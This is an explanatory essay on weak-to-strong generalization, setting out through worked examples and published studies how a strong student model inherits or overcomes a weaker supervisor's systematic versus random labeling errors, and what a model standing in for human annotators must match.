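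In an appendix, Burns and colleagues controlled the errors directly. They trained simple classifiers on the numerical features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. The researchers then trained the student on gold labels instead, flipping some at random so that they were only as accurate as the supervisor's labels. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

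For the mixed case, some of the labels from one such supervisor were flipped at random. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it learned the reproducible errors but not the random ones.

The researchers also returned to ordinary fine-tuning and made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. One set had its wrong labels on the longest texts, and another had them on the texts that were easiest for the gold-trained large model. The share of the gap recovered varied widely between the sets. Students learned to reproduce the errors on long texts much faster than they learned to reproduce a real small model's errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

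In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each item that stated the supervisor's label, so the student could copy the label just by repeating it. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A training method that reinforces the student's own confident answers, even when they contradict the labels, had recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks but recovered about 0.05 in this test.

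### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose two supervisors label 1,000 articles by whether they criticise the city council, and each is wrong on 200. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second mislabels the 200 articles in which the only criticism comes from a quoted resident, marking them all "no criticism".

Nothing in the text helps the student predict where the first supervisor will be wrong, so the best it can do is give the right label a probability of 80% on every article. When it has to choose, it picks the more probable label, which is the right one. With enough articles, it can be right nearly every time.

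The second supervisor's labels follow a rule that the student can learn, namely that quoted criticism doesn't count. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If the student gives the right answer a probability of 80% on every item, its average penalty is about 0.50 with either supervisor. With the first supervisor, it can lower the penalty further only by memorising individual labels. With the second, it can lower the penalty to zero by learning the rule, so training pushes it to copy the mistake.

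The student can end up less accurate than its supervisor. Suppose it would reach 95% accuracy with gold labels, and it misapplies the second supervisor's rule 5% of the time. It would be right on 760 of the 800 ordinary articles and, by accident, on 10 of the 200 that quote a resident, which gives it 77% accuracy compared with the supervisor's 80%.

Guo and Yang observed much larger drops. On a set of questions about everyday ethics, the supervisor, Llama 2 7B, was right 79% of the time. Llama 3 8B scored only 60.5% after training on the supervisor's labels, against a ceiling of 86.5%. Copying the supervisor's mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect copy would have scored 79%. When the researchers kept only the questions that the supervisor answered consistently when the choices were reordered, the student reached 80.9%.

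Human errors probably fall between those of these two supervisors. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that language models tended to give people's wrong labels a higher probability than artificially generated wrong labels. An experiment that simulates human errors by flipping labels at random therefore probably understates how many of them a student would learn.

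### Supervisors that differ from their students

When the student and its supervisor miss different items, the supervisor's labels can correct some of the student's errors, and the student's earlier training may keep it from learning some of the supervisor's. If they miss the same items, the labels only confirm the student's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* using a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA uses the same formula as error consistency but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match. Expected agreement is the level two independent models would reach if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

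In the four-category version of the 1,000-item example, the annotators were both right on 740 items and chose the same wrong label on 54, so they agreed on 79.4%. Expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 / 3, or 0.69. CAPA is therefore (0.794 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.34, compared with an error consistency of 0.41. The two measures would be equal if there were only two possible labels.

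CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to their answers. If one model gives "yes" 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA counts this as about half an agreement, which is the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities would match.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three student models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the student in each pair on its supervisor's labels for 15 tasks. Before training, they measured the similarity between the two models with CAPA. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and improvement.

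Much of this correlation reflects accuracy. A student that starts out badly on a task has little in common with a competent supervisor and also has the most to gain. When the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They also note that they haven't shown that the differences caused the gains. Showing that would require making one model less similar to another without making it worse.

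The average accuracies show how much a student learned from its supervisor.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on gold labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or gold-trained student right | 89.2% |

By these averages, the students recovered a little under half of the gap. The last row implies that the supervisor was right and the gold-trained student was wrong on about 3% of the items. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% of these right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That is only about 1.2 points of accuracy, and even this may be too high, because two copies of a model trained on different labels will disagree on some items anyway. On another 10% of the items, the gold-trained student was right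 and the supervisor was wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 72% of these right, so most of its advantage over the supervisor came from abilities it already had.

These results suggest one way a small model could be a poor substitute for a human supervisor. The rough comparisons of error correlations suggested that models share more errors with one another than with people. If so, a person's labels might help a student more than equally accurate labels from a small model, and the experiments would be too pessimistic. But Burns and colleagues warn that a student trained on human writing may find human errors especially easy to learn, which would make the experiments too optimistic. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

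### A theorem about the student's misfit

In some settings, the student's improvement has a guaranteed minimum. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Misfit is the difference that remains between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training. All three quantities are average squared differences.

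The two supervisors of the city council articles illustrate the theorem. If "criticism" is coded as 1 and "no criticism" as 0, each supervisor is off by 1 on a fifth of the articles, so its squared error is 0.20. The first supervisor's errors are random, so the student's best prediction is 0.8 when the right answer is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. This prediction differs from the label by 0.2 on 80% of the articles and by 0.8 on the other 20%, which gives a misfit of 0.16. The theorem therefore limits the student's error to 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is also its actual error. The student can reproduce every label from the second supervisor, so the misfit is 0 and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

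The proof is geometric. Of all the predictions the student could make, training picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. If the truth is also among those possible predictions, the lines from the chosen prediction to the labels and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

It holds under four conditions:

- Training minimises squared error.
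- The student's possible predictions form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also possible. This is true when researchers train only a model's last linear layer, but not in general when they fine-tune the whole model.
- The correct answers are within the student's reach.
- Training finds the exact best fit, as if there were unlimited data.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a loss based on differences between probability distributions, which is closer to how developers train language models. They also warn that fitting weak labels too closely can harm the student, as it did in the experiments with GPT-4 models.

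Adding random errors to the labels raises the misfit, so a large misfit alone doesn't show that the supervisor is good. The supervisor's error minus the misfit limits the student's error, and calculating that difference requires some gold labels.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from several supervisors at once. The students are linear, and each inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern the student can represent.

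Li and Cai also prove that, for a given set of correlations between the supervisors' errors, the student's error can lie anywhere within a range. The proof covers only squared error and linear students, and their experiments use artificial data. But a human annotator and a model that replaces them are two supervisors in this sense, so measuring how much their errors overlap can't by itself show that they would train equally good students.

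### What a faithful stand-in must match

A model that replaces a human annotator must at least match the human's error rate, because a strong model learns less from labels with more errors. The examples above show that matching the error rate is not enough.

A model that replaces human annotators must also make its errors on the same kinds of item as they do. On yes-or-no questions, a student that learns the most probable label will copy its supervisor's errors on any kind of item that it can recognise and that the supervisor usually gets wrong. For example, a person who guesses on articles with quoted criticism will be right about half the time and give the student no consistent rule to learn, while a person who always misreads those articles will teach it the wrong rule.

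When there are more than two labels, what a student learns also depends on which wrong labels it is trained on. Suppose there are four categories, and a person and a stand-in mislabel exactly the same 60% of a certain kind of article, so their error consistency is 1. The person always chooses the same wrong category, so that category gets 60% of the labels and the student learns it. The stand-in spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong categories, so each gets 20% of the labels while the right one gets 40%, and its student learns the right answer.

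Finally, the stand-in's errors must be as easy for the student to learn as the person's. This depends on the student, so a stand-in that works for one may fail for another. If all of a person's mistakes involve sarcasm, for example, a small student may not learn that pattern, while a larger one may learn it and make the same mistakes.

Even on yes-or-no questions, partial overlap in errors can be misleading. In the next example, a person mislabels all 100 articles that contain only quoted criticism and another 100 scattered among the remaining 900. Two stand-ins also make 200 errors each. The last column assumes that the student has enough data to ignore scattered errors and would otherwise label every article correctly.

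| Supervisor | Errors on quoted criticism | Scattered errors | Errors shared with the person | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 100 | | 100 |
| Stand-in A | 100 | 100, all on different articles from the person's | 100 | 100 |
| Stand-in B | 0 | 200, including the person's 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both stand-ins are as accurate as the person and share half of the person's errors, so each has an error consistency of about 0.38 with the person. Only stand-in A predicts what a student would learn from the person. A researcher who used stand-in B would conclude that the student can overcome all of its supervisor's mistakes.

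Stand-in A works although it shares none of the person's scattered errors. If all the person's errors were scattered, a stand-in could train the same student without sharing any of them. A stand-in therefore doesn't always need to make errors on the same items as the person, as long as it reproduces the errors that follow a pattern.

This applies when labels are plentiful. When labels are scarce, the student has fewer correct examples to outweigh scattered errors, and it matters more which items are mislabeled.

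### Experiments with both human and model supervisors

The direct test would be to train the same student model on the same items twice, once with a person's labels and once with a model's, keeping the error rate equal. No such experiment seems to have been published, though the large literature on noisy labels could contain one. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites researchers who argue that errors in language models' labels have been studied less than human or artificial errors.

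The closest experiment used both kinds of supervisor but didn't match them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied two kinds of human input to chatbot training: example answers, and choices between pairs of answers. They used small models to simulate unreliable people on mathematics, database queries and instruction following. They trained a student model on the example answers, then compared two ways of using the choices. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains the student on the choices themselves. Their own method uses the choices to replace poor example answers with better ones written by a model, then retrains the student from scratch.

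With small models as supervisors, direct preference optimisation brought little or no improvement, while the researchers' own method consistently helped. The researchers then recruited online workers and put them under time pressure. The workers answered 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had 30 seconds to a minute to choose between two answers. The student model was Llama 3 70B.

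The new method won again, as it had in the simulation. But with human choices, direct preference optimisation could improve the student quickly at first before progress stalled. The human results looked most like a simulation in which the example answers were unreliable but the choices were reliable. Apparently, the small models had been much worse than hurried people at choosing between answers. Since the tasks and the amount of data also differed, the study can't show whether students respond differently to human and model errors.

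One worker's mistake shows how human errors can be harmless to a strong student model. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, the worker described a natural forest missing from maps. A large model can already define the term, and a single mistake like this has no pattern that the model could apply elsewhere. In a later round, a worker replaced the answer with the student's own correct explanation.

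A matched experiment would need items with careful gold labels and enough labels from one person, or from several people who make similar mistakes. Researchers could then train three copies of the student: one on the human labels, one on a model's labels with the same error rate, and one on gold labels with random errors added at the same rate. The third copy would show whether the pattern of errors matters for that task. Comparing which items the students miss would be as important as comparing their accuracy, because equally accurate students can learn different mistakes.

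### Simulating people who label worse than models

Models that make errors as often as people are getting harder to find, because current models often label more accurately than people, as they did on the Spanish newspaper articles. Nahum and colleagues found that confident models were better than crowd workers at detecting wrong labels, although the crowd workers had minimal qualifications and no special training. A researcher who wants to simulate such annotators must use a weaker model or make a strong one less accurate.

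A weaker model can make mistakes as often as people do and still miss items that people find easy, as in the word puzzles. Telling a strong model to answer like a weak student barely changed its accuracy on exam questions.

A researcher can produce any error rate by flipping a strong model's labels at random, but a student model discards random errors more easily than any other kind.

It may be better to fine-tune a model on labels from real people, including their mistakes. If the appendix experiment by Burns and colleagues generalizes, this model will learn the human mistakes that follow a pattern and drop most of the rest. The researcher can then add random errors to the model's labels until its error rate matches that of the people, and use it to label far more items than they could. But the model can't pass on a pattern that it is too small to learn, and a larger student trained directly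 on the human labels might still learn that pattern.
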